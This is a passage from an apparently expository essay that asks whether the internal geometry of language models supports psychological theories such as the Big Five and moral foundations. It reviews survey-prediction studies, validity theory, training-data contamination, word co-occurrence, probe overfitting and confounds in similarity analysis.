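The questionnaire is also freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, partly because they never told the models what they were looking for. I don't find that very reassuring, because a model trained on a list of the items grouped by value could have learned the grouping without being told to use it.

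### Predicting people's answers

If language reflects how people differ, a model should be able to tell from the wording of two survey items whether people who agree with one tend to agree with the other. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, built SurveyBot3000 to do this. They started from a small open sentence-embedding model, which had trouble with opposites. It placed "I am the life of the party" slightly closer to "I keep in the background" than to "I make friends easily". They trained it first to give contradictory sentences negative similarities, and then on 74,339 correlations between items in real survey data.

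For a preregistered test, they used 246 items absent from that training data, covering clinical, social and occupational psychology as well as personality and attitudes. They kept 387 respondents after dropping careless ones. The model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between items, after an adjustment for sampling error, and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. Without the adjustment, accuracy for pairs of items ranged from 0.34 within attitudes to 0.75 within occupational psychology.

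These results show that the wording of survey items carries a great deal of information about how people answer them. They are much weaker evidence that a model finds the structure without being taught it, because Hommel and Arslan taught their model, SurveyBot3000, about personality structure. The relevant comparison is the original model without the extra training, which reached a correlation of 0.33 for items, or about 11% of the variance, against 35% for SurveyBot3000.

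Abdurahman, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Personality Assessment*, predicted individual answers using data from 2,749 people who had rated themselves on 100 Big Five items. For each person, they hid ten items at a time, found the five remaining items whose embeddings were closest to each hidden one, and averaged the person's ratings of those five. The embeddings came from an existing sentence model that was given no information about which trait an item belonged to. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.45 on average. The correlation was only 0.13 with embeddings made by averaging separate word vectors, which ignore word order.

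Abdurahman and colleagues also paid people to do the same task for 60 of the participants. The human judges scored 0.49 and the model 0.47, a difference well within chance, and the participants who were hard for the judges to predict tended to be hard for the model too (a correlation of 0.76). Some of this accuracy may come from tone, because most people agree with flattering statements about themselves and reject unflattering ones. A method that only told these apart would therefore score above zero. The judges had never met the participants and presumably relied on general ideas about which traits go together. The model may have learned the same ideas from text, whether or not they are accurate.

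### What validity requires

Psychologists have long debated what counts as evidence that a test measures a real attribute of people, and the two best-known answers lead to very different conclusions about a match with a language model.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that people are assumed to have and that affects how they do on a test. Because no single outside measure can settle whether a test captures a construct, researchers spell out laws that link it to other constructs and to things they can observe, then check whether the observations agree. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of laws a nomological network. For example, an anxiety test should predict how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam, and should have little to do with their social class.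 When the observations agree, the theory and the test both gain support, but researchers can at best adopt the construct, not prove it correct.

A fit with a model's activations could be one more observation in a theory's network of laws and observations, but only if one of those laws connects people's psychology to text. The lexical hypothesis is roughly such a law for personality traits. Moral foundations theory has no obvious equivalent, and it doesn't specify how close sentences about loyalty should be to sentences about authority in a model's activations. Without such a law, a poor fit is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that when two tests unexpectedly disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct.

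In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a stricter standard, by which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores, not just what the scores correlate with. For a language model, this would mean tracing how people's traits affect their writing and how training on that writing shapes the activations, which none of the studies above does. A match could arise simply because survey answers and embeddings both depend on what the items mean.

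Survey data are also an imperfect standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A model that matches such a measure may also reproduce its faults.

A study of GPT-4 shows that structure can be predictable even when the theory behind it is false. The researchers had GPT-4 write one questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, and another based on astrology. According to ITEdgeNews' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses, study finds*, GPT-4 then predicted people's average answers and the correlations between questions for both, before anyone had taken them. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* adds that GPT-4 wrote personality-style questions even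 from an oven manual. Presumably the astrology items described ordinary traits, such as stubbornness or generosity. Astrologers could be right that some of these traits go together but wrong that the stars have anything to do with it.

### Covariation, conceptions and causes

Psychological theories can also be right about one thing and wrong about another. A theory may include claims about how traits vary together across people, how people conceive of traits, or what causes people's judgments. The layout of a model's activations is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

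A better fit bears most directly on people's conceptions of traits, meaning which traits they regard as similar, as opposites, or as likely to occur in the same person. Writers reveal these conceptions whenever they describe someone, and predicting text requires them. For example, "generous" is more likely than "ruthless" to follow "kind and". Geng and colleagues' result is evidence about conceptions because their human ratings were impressions of fictional characters. The warmth and competence theory, which is a theory of impressions, is also mostly about conceptions.

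The Big Five is usually understood as a theory of which traits vary together across people. For example, people who are more talkative than average also tend to be more assertive. A survey can measure this because it records both traits for each person. A language model learns from text by many writers, usually with nothing to show that two passages are about the same person. It therefore mostly learns which traits writers perceive as going together, and those perceptions may be inaccurate. Suppose that novelists and journalists keep describing gifted artists as unstable, while careful surveys find no relation between talent and stability. A model would place talent and instability close together, which would accurately reflect how writers conceive of artists but not what artists are like. A real correlation that nobody had noticed might hardly affect the text.

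This makes the evidence about covariation indirect, but not negligible. People notice a good deal about one another, and the value study's correlation of 0.74 is with survey answers. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, likewise found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations among people's attitudes on diverse topics. But survey answers are verbal too, and researchers dispute how far they record the meanings of the words. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites work from 2014 in which similarity of wording accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire.

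A model's internals provide the least evidence about causes, such as the evolutionary origins that moral foundations theory proposes. Two people might condemn a deserter, one because an evolved concern for loyalty produces the judgment, and the other because she perceives harm to her country, as the theory of dyadic morality proposes. Both may write that deserting was a disgraceful betrayal, and training on that sentence gives a model no information about which process produced it. The layout of the model's internals would matter only if a causal theory also implied something about how people conceive of moral wrongs. For instance, if writers never distinguished disloyalty from other wrongs, someone who believes in a separate loyalty mechanism would need to explain why.

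Knowing exactly how traits vary across people would not reveal the causes. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that measurement models of differences between people do not apply to individuals. Five dimensions could summarize how a population varies even if nobody had five corresponding mechanisms in their head.

Comparing fit therefore favors theories of impressions over theories of actual differences between people. We might expect warmth and competence to fit a model's activations better than the Big Five do, even if the Big Five were entirely right about how people differ, because the activations mainly reflect conceptions. Such a result would support warmth and competence as an account of impressions without counting much against the Big Five.

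### Finding the Big Five where it came from

One objection is that psychologists derived the Big Five from trait words. Saucier (2022), in *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology*, credits studies of trait words with helping psychologists agree on a few broad dimensions of personality. Finding those dimensions in a model trained on words partly repeats the derivation. The overlap is large in Cutler and Condon's main study, which used the same 435 words and the same language as the earlier study and also extracted principal components. If a list has forty words for sociability and three for sense of humour, sociability will probably look like a major dimension in both datasets, whatever people are like.

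The repeat is still useful because it doesn't use human raters. People who rate hundreds of words get tired, misunderstand some of them, or favour one end of the scale, but these habits can't explain the structure in a language model's activations. Cutler and Condon also reran the analysis on the 1936 list of nearly 18,000 words and recovered the first three components again. This makes it less likely that those three come from how later researchers shortened the list.

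Other artefacts remain after the change of method. A rater who likes someone may give that person good marks for everything, and a writer may describe someone they like just as favourably. DeBERTa's first component looks partly like general approval. It includes "amiable" and "generous", as agreeableness should, but "intelligent" belongs to it almost as strongly.

A replication is also informative because it can fail, as this one did for neuroticism and openness. Cutler and Condon still regard both as well-established traits, and doubt only that they belong among the few most basic dimensions. Their models date from early 2022 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones matched the human ratings best, so today's much larger models might recover more of the traits.

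Theories that did not come from word lists face a harder test. Schwartz's values did fairly well on such a test, although it used questionnaire items written with the theory in mind. A test using text that nobody wrote to express a theory would be harder still. Yu and colleagues came close to this with Reddit posts, and the individualizing and binding groups did not appear. This is only weak evidence against these groups, because they are partly a claim about which concerns the same people tend to endorse, and a model's internal layout is only indirect evidence about that.

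## The view that a better fit reflects the training text

A skeptic can accept every measurement so far and still doubt that it reveals much about human or artificial minds. A language model has only processed text and has never been afraid or kept a promise, so any structure researchers find in how it represents fear or loyalty presumably comes from how people write about them. On this view, if one theory fits the model better than its rival, the training text also fits that theory better, and careful word counts might have shown the same thing without a model.

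The best support for this view comes from the months of the year. Several models represent the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order, although nobody trained the models to do so. Researchers can now derive this circle mathematically from how often the names of the months appear near one another. The same kind of word counts might also produce a circle of emotions.

However, people who say that the text favours a theory may mean any of three things:

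- The text contains the theory itself, in encyclopedia articles, textbooks and published questionnaires.
- The theory's key words are common.
- Ordinary writers, most of whom have never heard of the theory, use its concepts in patterns that match it.

These claims need different evidence, because ordinary usage could match a theory perfectly even if the theory's key words were rare and nobody had written about it.

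### Textbooks and questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how much 21 models had memorized about four published questionnaires, which cover the Big Five, Schwartz's values, the moral foundations and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models included open models with 14 to 405 billion parameters and commercial systems such as GPT-5.

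Han and colleagues first tested whether the models had memorized the questionnaire items. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked for the exact wording. They scored each answer by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the item, divided by the average item length, so 0 is perfect and a blank answer would score 1. The models averaged 1.92, and 10 of the 21 did worse than a blank because they paraphrased the items or refused at length. The models did better at filling in a missing key word, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". They recovered 41% of these words on average, and GPT-5 recovered 79%.

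The next tests measured evaluation memorization, or knowledge of how the questionnaires work. The models averaged 0.95 at matching items to the dimensions those items measure, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When asked how many points each answer earns, including on reverse-scored items, they were off by 0.33 points on average. In target score matching, they had to choose the answer that would produce a given score. They missed by 0.44 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by only 0.11.

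| Questionnaire | Missing words recovered | Matching items to dimensions | Error in points per answer | Error in hitting a target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 36% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Schwartz's values | 59% | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Moral foundations | 38% | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Dark triad | 31% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the Big Five and values questionnaires are the most contaminated. For the Big Five, that conclusion depends on the measure, because models correctly filled in slightly fewer missing words in its questionnaire than in the moral foundations questionnaire.

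A model could also pass most of these tests just by understanding English. Anyone who knows what "talkative" means can match it to extraversion, and can see that agreeing with it should raise an extraversion score. The study included no newly written items, which would have shown how much of the performance comes from understanding. The values questionnaire had the best word recovery and the worst matching, which we would not expect if matching came from memory, although matching may also be harder there because it has ten dimensions to choose from and the Big Five has five.

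Correctly filling in missing words is better evidence that a model saw a questionnaire in training. "I see myself as someone who is..." could end with "reserved" or many other traits, so GPT-5's 82% score on the Big Five questionnaire is hard to explain without memorization. But most studies of activations use smaller models. The four open models in this study, which have 14 to 70 billion parameters, recovered only 28% to 35% of the missing words across the four questionnaires, and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

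All these tests concern what models answer, not how they arrange concepts. Textbooks could affect a similarity matrix only by changing how close the concepts lie, for instance by repeatedly listing care next to fairness. The size of this effect probably depends on the words. "Agreeableness" and "neuroticism" appear mostly in writing about psychology, whereas "kind" and "anxious" appear in all kinds of writing, and only a tiny share of their uses come from textbooks. Textbooks are therefore more likely to affect the results of studies that use the names of a theory's dimensions than those of studies that use everyday adjectives or stories.

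Textbooks in the training data could still bias a comparison between theories. Far more people have written about the Big Five than about HEXACO, and about moral foundations than about morality as cooperation, so the better-known theory might fit better even if both were equally good. Han and colleagues didn't test a questionnaire for HEXACO or morality as cooperation, so we don't know how much more models have seen of the better-known theories.

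Some results count against this explanation. The individualizing and binding groups didn't show up in the activations, and two of the Big Five traits were missing from Cutler and Condon's model. These groups and traits are all standard textbook material, so they should have appeared if textbooks strongly influenced these arrangements.

### Common words

A theory might also fit better because its key words are common in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that frequency affects a model's internals, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, in two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), all open models with public training text.

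For each relation, they looked for one simple rule that turns the activations for any subject into the activations for its object:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list of activations for the subject (France, say), o is the list for the object (Paris), W is a table of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. They fitted the rule using eight examples, then tested whether they could use it to edit a subject's activations and change the model's answer, for example from the trumpet to the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if such edits worked more than 90% of the time.

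They also searched about 2 trillion words and word fragments of OLMo's training text for some 10,000 names. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, relations consistently passed the 90% mark once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether a relation reached this threshold early or late in training.

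The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of these joint appearances, 0.66 with how often the subject appeared, and 0.59 with how often the object appeared. So even in this study, how often two words appeared together predicted the success of an edit better than how common either word was.

Models can also recall rare facts without representing them neatly. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. If the same were true of psychological concepts, a theory with obscure vocabulary might fit poorly even though the model used its concepts correctly.

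However, we don't know that this holds for concepts like loyalty. Merullo and colleagues covered 25 factual relations and left non-factual associations for later work, partly because these are harder to count. Loyalty doesn't map to any one word the way France maps to Paris, so there is no obvious pair to count. A rule that turns countries into capitals is also different from a direction along which loyalty varies. We therefore can't use the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000 to work out how much text a model needs to represent loyalty. The study is also correlational, since nobody changed the frequencies and retrained the models.

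Even if frequency does help a model form a clean direction for each concept, this doesn't explain the angles between directions, which are what a theory's groupings predict. Frequency can affect measured angles through noise. Suppose two directions have a true cosine of c, but researchers measure each with some error, so that the measured versions have cosines of r₁ and r₂ with the true ones. If the errors are unrelated, then

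measured cosine ≈ r₁ × r₂ × c

Suppose four concepts all have true cosines of 0.4 with one another. Two are common and easy to measure (r = 0.95), and two are rare and hard to measure (r = 0.6). The measured cosine is then 0.36 between the common concepts, 0.14 between the rare ones and 0.23 for the mixed pairs. If a theory groups the common concepts together and the rare ones together, its within-group average is about 0.02 above its between-group average. If a theory pairs each common concept with a rare one, the difference is about −0.01. The first theory fits better by a tiny margin, even though the concepts have no true groups.

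This kind of noise probably matters little for the moral foundations. At the eighth layer of Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, all six directions were about equally reproducible, with average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.84 between each original direction and versions computed from resampled sentences. A skeptic needs to look at which words appear together to explain a strong grouping.

### How co-occurrence produces a shape

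*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle of months from word counts as follows.

1. They go through 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and estimate Pᵢⱼ, the probability that words i and j appear within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. They also estimate Pᵢ, the overall probability of word i.
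2. They compare each pair with what chance would produce: Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ). This is zero if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.
3. They use an earlier result about word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single list of numbers. Training adjusts these lists until the product of two words' lists, u · v, is roughly Mᵢⱼ. The table M therefore determines how the words are arranged.
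4. They observe that the value for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. January and March have about the same value as June and August.
5. They prove that the principal components of any table with this symmetry are waves, one set of which rises and falls once around the year. Because co-occurrence fades with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and plotting the months on the two slowest gives a circle.

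An invented example with the four seasons shows why. Suppose each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one. All four words have the same score on one component, so it only reflects that they are seasons. The next two components are equally strong. One has winter and summer at opposite ends and the other seasons at zero, and the second does the same for spring and autumn. Plotted on these two components, the seasons form a square, in order and equally far from the centre. The last component, a quarter as strong, separates winter and summer from spring and autumn.

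Word frequency almost cancels out of this calculation. If people started writing about winter twice as often, but in the same contexts, Pᵢⱼ and Pᵢ would both double and Mᵢⱼ would hardly change. So in word2vec, a concept's position depends on which words it appears with, not how often it appears.

The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of an open Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve in both, and the strongest components for US states vary gradually across the map. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also finds that January appears more often with February and December than with August. In its experiments with small networks, related words clustered clearly when the network had to represent many of them in few dimensions.

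The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues reset the values for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, because words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also depend on the time of year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. If moral or personality words behave the same way, deleting every textbook passage that lists a theory's categories might barely change their arrangement.

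### From months to psychological theories

The same mathematics could produce the circumplex. If emotion words appeared together more often the closer they were on Russell's circle, and nothing else mattered, word2vec would arrange them in a circle. The mathematics might also explain the V-shaped layout that *Latent Structure of Affective Representations* found. For words along an open line, such as years, the strongest component runs from one end to the other and the next separates both ends from the middle, so plotting the two together gives an arch. A single scale from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant would form the same arch, with neutral text at the bend, so part of what looks like arousal may come from the shape of one scale. This is speculative, since nobody seems to have checked whether emotion words have the necessary symmetry.

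Many psychological theories predict groups rather than circles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to categories within categories. Nava and Wyart use WordNet, a database that places each noun under more general ones, so that "owl" comes under "bird", then "animal", then "organism". Words that are closer in this tree appear together more often. From this, they prove that the strongest components of word2vec embeddings should separate the broadest categories, and weaker components should separate finer ones. For living things, one component should separate plants from animals, and weaker ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

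They found this pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model uses to score possible next words. Across thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet, the match was much closer than when they shuffled the words.

In the invented example of two theories about concepts A to D, suppose the cosines in the table were values of M instead, with a value of 1 for each concept with itself. Apart from what all four concepts share, the strongest component separates A and B from C and D, as theory 1 predicts. The next component, about two-thirds as strong, separates A and C from B and D, as theory 2 predicts. Theory 1 would fit better because writers use A with B, and C with D, more often than they use the other pairs.

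A model may still use an arrangement that originates in its training text. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which models use circular arrangements for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month five months after November. Nava and Wyart, however, weaken one argument for use. Other researchers had found that the direction separating birds from other animals is nearly perpendicular to the direction for animals in general, and had suggested that this lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart got the same near-perpendicular angles from vectors they built purely from a co-occurrence curve, so the angles alone aren't evidence that a model uses the arrangement.

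The derivation's proofs cover only word2vec and similar methods. For large language models, the evidence is only a close resemblance on a few topics. Language models also use context, which pairwise counts leave out. For example, "May" is out of place among the months in word2vec because it is also a verb, but in Gemma the months move closer to a circle from layer to layer when the prompt makes the meaning clear. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their tests, and many moral words, such as "care", are ambiguous.

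Another difficulty is that writers often use opposites in the same passage, so word counts tend to place them close together, whereas a theory of personality puts them at opposite ends of a dimension. Results on survey answers also suggest that word-level statistics aren't enough. For example, Abdurahman and colleagues' predictions were much worse with averaged word vectors than with a model that processes whole sentences. Some of what makes a theory fit may therefore be in the text but not in its pairwise word counts.

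### The missing word counts

Researchers could test much of this by counting how often rival theories and their vocabularies occur in a model's training text. No published study appears to have done so for a model whose activations have been compared with those theories. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, attributes the arrangement of the moral foundations to corpus statistics but doesn't count anything in the corpus.

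The nearest attempt, *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024), counts the terms for each moral foundation in the two public datasets used to fine-tune Zephyr, an open chat model. "Care" and "caring" were the most common, and the paper uses this to explain why models such as Falcon appeal to care so often. But Falcon is a different model, and fine-tuning data is only a small part of what a chat model learns from. The count covers only the terms of moral foundations theory, and many uses of "care" have nothing to do with morality, as in "health care" or "I don't care".

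Other studies count words in general collections of text. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked how often 304 moral terms appeared in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. It sorted the terms into general morality and the five original foundations, and the frequency of each set rose and fell in a different pattern. A model trained mostly on older books would therefore be trained on a different mix of moral words than one trained on recent books, but the study has no separate vocabulary for a rival theory.

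Personality research comes a little closer. Roivainen's *Age of acquisition of personality terms* relates the frequency of adjectives from both the Big Five and HEXACO to how strongly each adjective belongs to a factor, but it does not count how much text favours either theory. In *Frequency of use metrics for American English person descriptors*, Condon and McDougald (2022) provide a searchable database of how often people use such words, and encourage language model researchers to use it. The database could supply the word frequencies for a comparison, but not the co-occurrences.

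The counting is feasible. Merullo and colleagues' search took about a day on 900 processors, and the models in Reblitz-Richardson's moral study belong to the same OLMo family, whose training text is public. Researchers could count mentions of each theory by name, uses of its key words, and how often words from different categories appear together compared with chance. If the counts of words appearing together fitted a theory as well as the model's activations did, the activations would add little to the case for that theory. If the activations still fitted better after controlling for the counts, the skeptic would need to point to something more complex in the text. Only experiments that alter the training text could settle what caused the arrangement.

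### Usage as evidence about people

If a fit came from textbooks, it would be weak evidence for the theory, because the model would only be repeating what psychologists have written. A fit that came from common vocabulary would be weak evidence too, since words can be common for many reasons. But tracing a fit to ordinary usage doesn't undermine it as evidence in the same way, because the usage itself needs an explanation.

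The circle of months comes from word counts, but it is also accurate, because the year is a cycle. People ski in winter and mention skiing alongside January, and a model learns the cycle from their writing. Personality words could work similarly. If kind people also tend to be patient, writers will notice and use the two words together, and a model will place the words close to each other. The model would then have learned a fact about people through word counts.

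But the same counts could also come from a mistaken belief among writers, like the one about gifted artists, or from novelists who needed characters who were both. So explaining a fit by ordinary usage shows how the model got its arrangement, but not whether the theory is true of people. That would require finding out why people write as they do.

Usage can also differ from reality in ways that are easy to miss. In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for historical years has kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss them, even though time passed no differently in those years. Moral and emotional words probably have similar distortions, since people write more about betrayal than about routine loyalty, but there is no independent standard like the calendar to check them against.

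## The view that a better fit reflects how the test was built

A critic can question the measured fit itself, which the earlier readings accept while disagreeing about its cause. Before running a model, researchers choose the sentences, the contrasts, the method for finding directions, the layer to report and how to turn each theory into numbers. Any of these choices can favour one theory. On this view, a better fit may mostly reflect the test, and another team could have reached the opposite conclusion with the same model.

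### Items written for one theory

Reblitz-Richardson started from hand-written examples of each moral foundation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expanded these into 1,200 candidate sentence pairs, and filtering cut them to 240. Every moral sentence therefore serves to illustrate a category of moral foundations theory. A probe that detects the category may be detecting little more than the cues the writer used to signal it.

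A test of morality as cooperation would need sentences written for that theory. According to moral foundations theory, a man who leaves his elderly father without food violates care, but a supporter of morality as cooperation would class this under family values. If all forty care sentences were about strangers, nobody could test what morality as cooperation predicts about family values, because no items would cover them. Comparing the theories only on the categories they share would leave out much of what makes them different.

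New items can also change the directions a lot. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the foundation directions in a 7-billion-parameter model from 30 short vignettes that other researchers had written and tested on people. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Under the same method, the cosines between directions for different foundations averaged about 0.41 within the original sentences, so the choice of items seems to have mattered more than the choice of foundation. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because five vignettes per foundation give noisy directions and all the directions in a set shared one neutral baseline, which raises the cosines between them.

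Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. The cosines are well above what random directions would give, but they could come from whatever all six foundations have in common. Comparing mismatched pairs, such as the old care direction with the new loyalty direction, would help show whether they do.

The choice of contrast sentences also affects the measured overlap between concepts. The directions for the non-moral control concepts were almost perpendicular when each sentence had its own neutral twin, but their average cosine was 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson contrasted them all with one shared set of neutral statements.

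Wording can even create a structure that looks psychological, as Baihan Lin (2026) shows in *COMPASS 2.0*. Some researchers use language models to score how closely a patient's speech matches each item on a questionnaire. If aⱼ is the embedding of item j and e is the embedding of a stretch of speech, the item's score is aⱼ · e. Suppose the speech carries no information about symptoms, and e just varies equally in all directions. Then

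covariance of scores j and k ∝ aⱼ · aₖ

and the right-hand side is simply how similar the two items' wording is. For example, a depression questionnaire and a trauma questionnaire have sleep items with a cosine of 0.90, so any talk of sleep raises both scores.

In Lin's simulations with no symptom signal, the table of item similarities still correlated at 0.47 with the true structure of symptoms, because Lin had made that structure partly resemble the items' wording, as it does in real surveys. In interviews with 189 people, the table from speech correlated at 0.42 with the table from their questionnaire answers, but only at 0.03 after controlling for wording. In a second sample of 86 people, the same control reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.13.

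### Probes with more weights than examples

Reblitz-Richardson's probes each had 2,048 weights and a threshold, and trained on 64 sentences. To separate the sentences perfectly, a probe needs weights w and a threshold term b such that

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1 to 64

where xᵢ is the list of activations for sentence i, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its label. That is 64 equations with 2,049 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning roughly that no point's location follows from the others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. There are about 18 quintillion ways to label 64 sentences, and a probe could fit every one of them. Perfect accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the model represents loyalty, or anything else.

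Adding a few hundred sentences would not solve the problem. A theorem from 1965, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies to neural networks, shows that a flat boundary can produce almost any labelling until the number of points approaches twice the number of dimensions. Here that limit would be about 4,100 sentences. Real activations are less scattered than random points, but *RAPTOR* (2026) found that its training sets were perfectly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

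Accuracy on new sentences is informative because a probe that has only fitted arbitrary labels will get about half of them right. The chance of guessing all 16 of Reblitz-Richardson's test sentences correctly is 1 in 65,536, so the probes had clearly learned more than arbitrary labels. However, a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

A probe can do well on new sentences by memorization if they repeat something from its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They worried that the probes were memorizing which words are usually nouns or verbs, which would also work on new sentences containing the same words. So they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever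 the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the label for each word.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex one can memorize nearly any set of labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

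A control task has to test for the shortcut researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it. For moral sentences, researchers might give a random label to each setting, such as hospitals or offices, and see whether probes learn those labels as easily as they learn the foundations.

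*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that the activations contribute nothing to a probe's success on random labels. One kind of probe in the paper reached 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective, but other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to control tasks that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations.

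The directions remain uncertain even when they classify new sentences accurately. With so few training sentences, many directions separate them equally well, and the training method determines which one researchers get. Reblitz-Richardson also tried a third method, which takes the main line of variation among the differences between paired sentences. The directions it produced classified sentences poorly and had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.26 with the probes' directions.

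### Noise that picks a winner

Suppose researchers derive each theory's matrix from people's ratings, and both theories have a true correlation of 0.6 with the model. They may still get different scores if one set of ratings is noisier. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise, from 0 to 1, and

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the theory's matrix × reliability of the model's matrix)

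Suppose both theories have a true correlation of 0.6 with the model's matrix, and the matrix is free of noise, with a reliability of 1. If the first theory's items have a reliability of 0.9, its observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.9, or about 0.57. If the second theory's items have a reliability of 0.5, its observed correlation is about 0.42. The first theory appears to fit much better, although the two fit equally well. The second would need a true correlation of about 0.80 to match the first's observed correlation.

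This probably favours established theories, because psychologists have had decades to improve their questionnaires. Closing the gap by adding items takes a lot of work, since raising a reliability of 0.5 to 0.9 requires nine times as many equally good items by the standard formula. It is easier to drop items from the better-measured theory's questionnaire until the two reliabilities match. Researchers can also divide each observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which gives 0.6 for both theories here, but this magnifies errors when the reliability is low or poorly estimated.

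An uncorrected correlation can understate how well a result replicates. In Lin's interviews, the tables from the two samples' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.56. This was the highest correlation we could expect, given the tables' reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46 (√(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.56).

### What a similarity matrix can hide

A similarity matrix records which items are close together but not why. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained an image network to sort photographs into ten categories. They trained a second network on the same photographs, each with one added pixel whose position gave away the category. The second network came to rely entirely on the pixel and did no better than chance without it.

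The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar. On images with the pixels, the similarity matrices of the two networks matched almost as closely as those of two ordinary networks, even though one network used the objects and the other used a pixel. The match was much weaker when the researchers put the pixels in positions unrelated to those similarities.

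Similar tricks worked with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and people, which is one reason brain scores need careful controls. For the human recordings, Dujmović and colleagues put the pixels for related categories near one another, without using the brain data to place them. The network still matched the recordings as well as an ordinary network did.

Moral sentences could contain a similar confound. Suppose the sentences about loyalty, authority and sanctity are mostly set in armies, courts and churches, while those about care, fairness and liberty mostly involve two private individuals. A model that represented only the setting would appear to separate the binding group from the individualizing group. Pairing each sentence with a neutral one on the same topic, as Reblitz-Richardson did, should remove much of this confound. Dujmović and colleagues stress that they haven't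 shown that confounds explain any published match. They also think comparing a system with a matrix built from an explicit theory is sounder than comparing it with another complex system. But using an explicit theory doesn't remove confounds in the items themselves.

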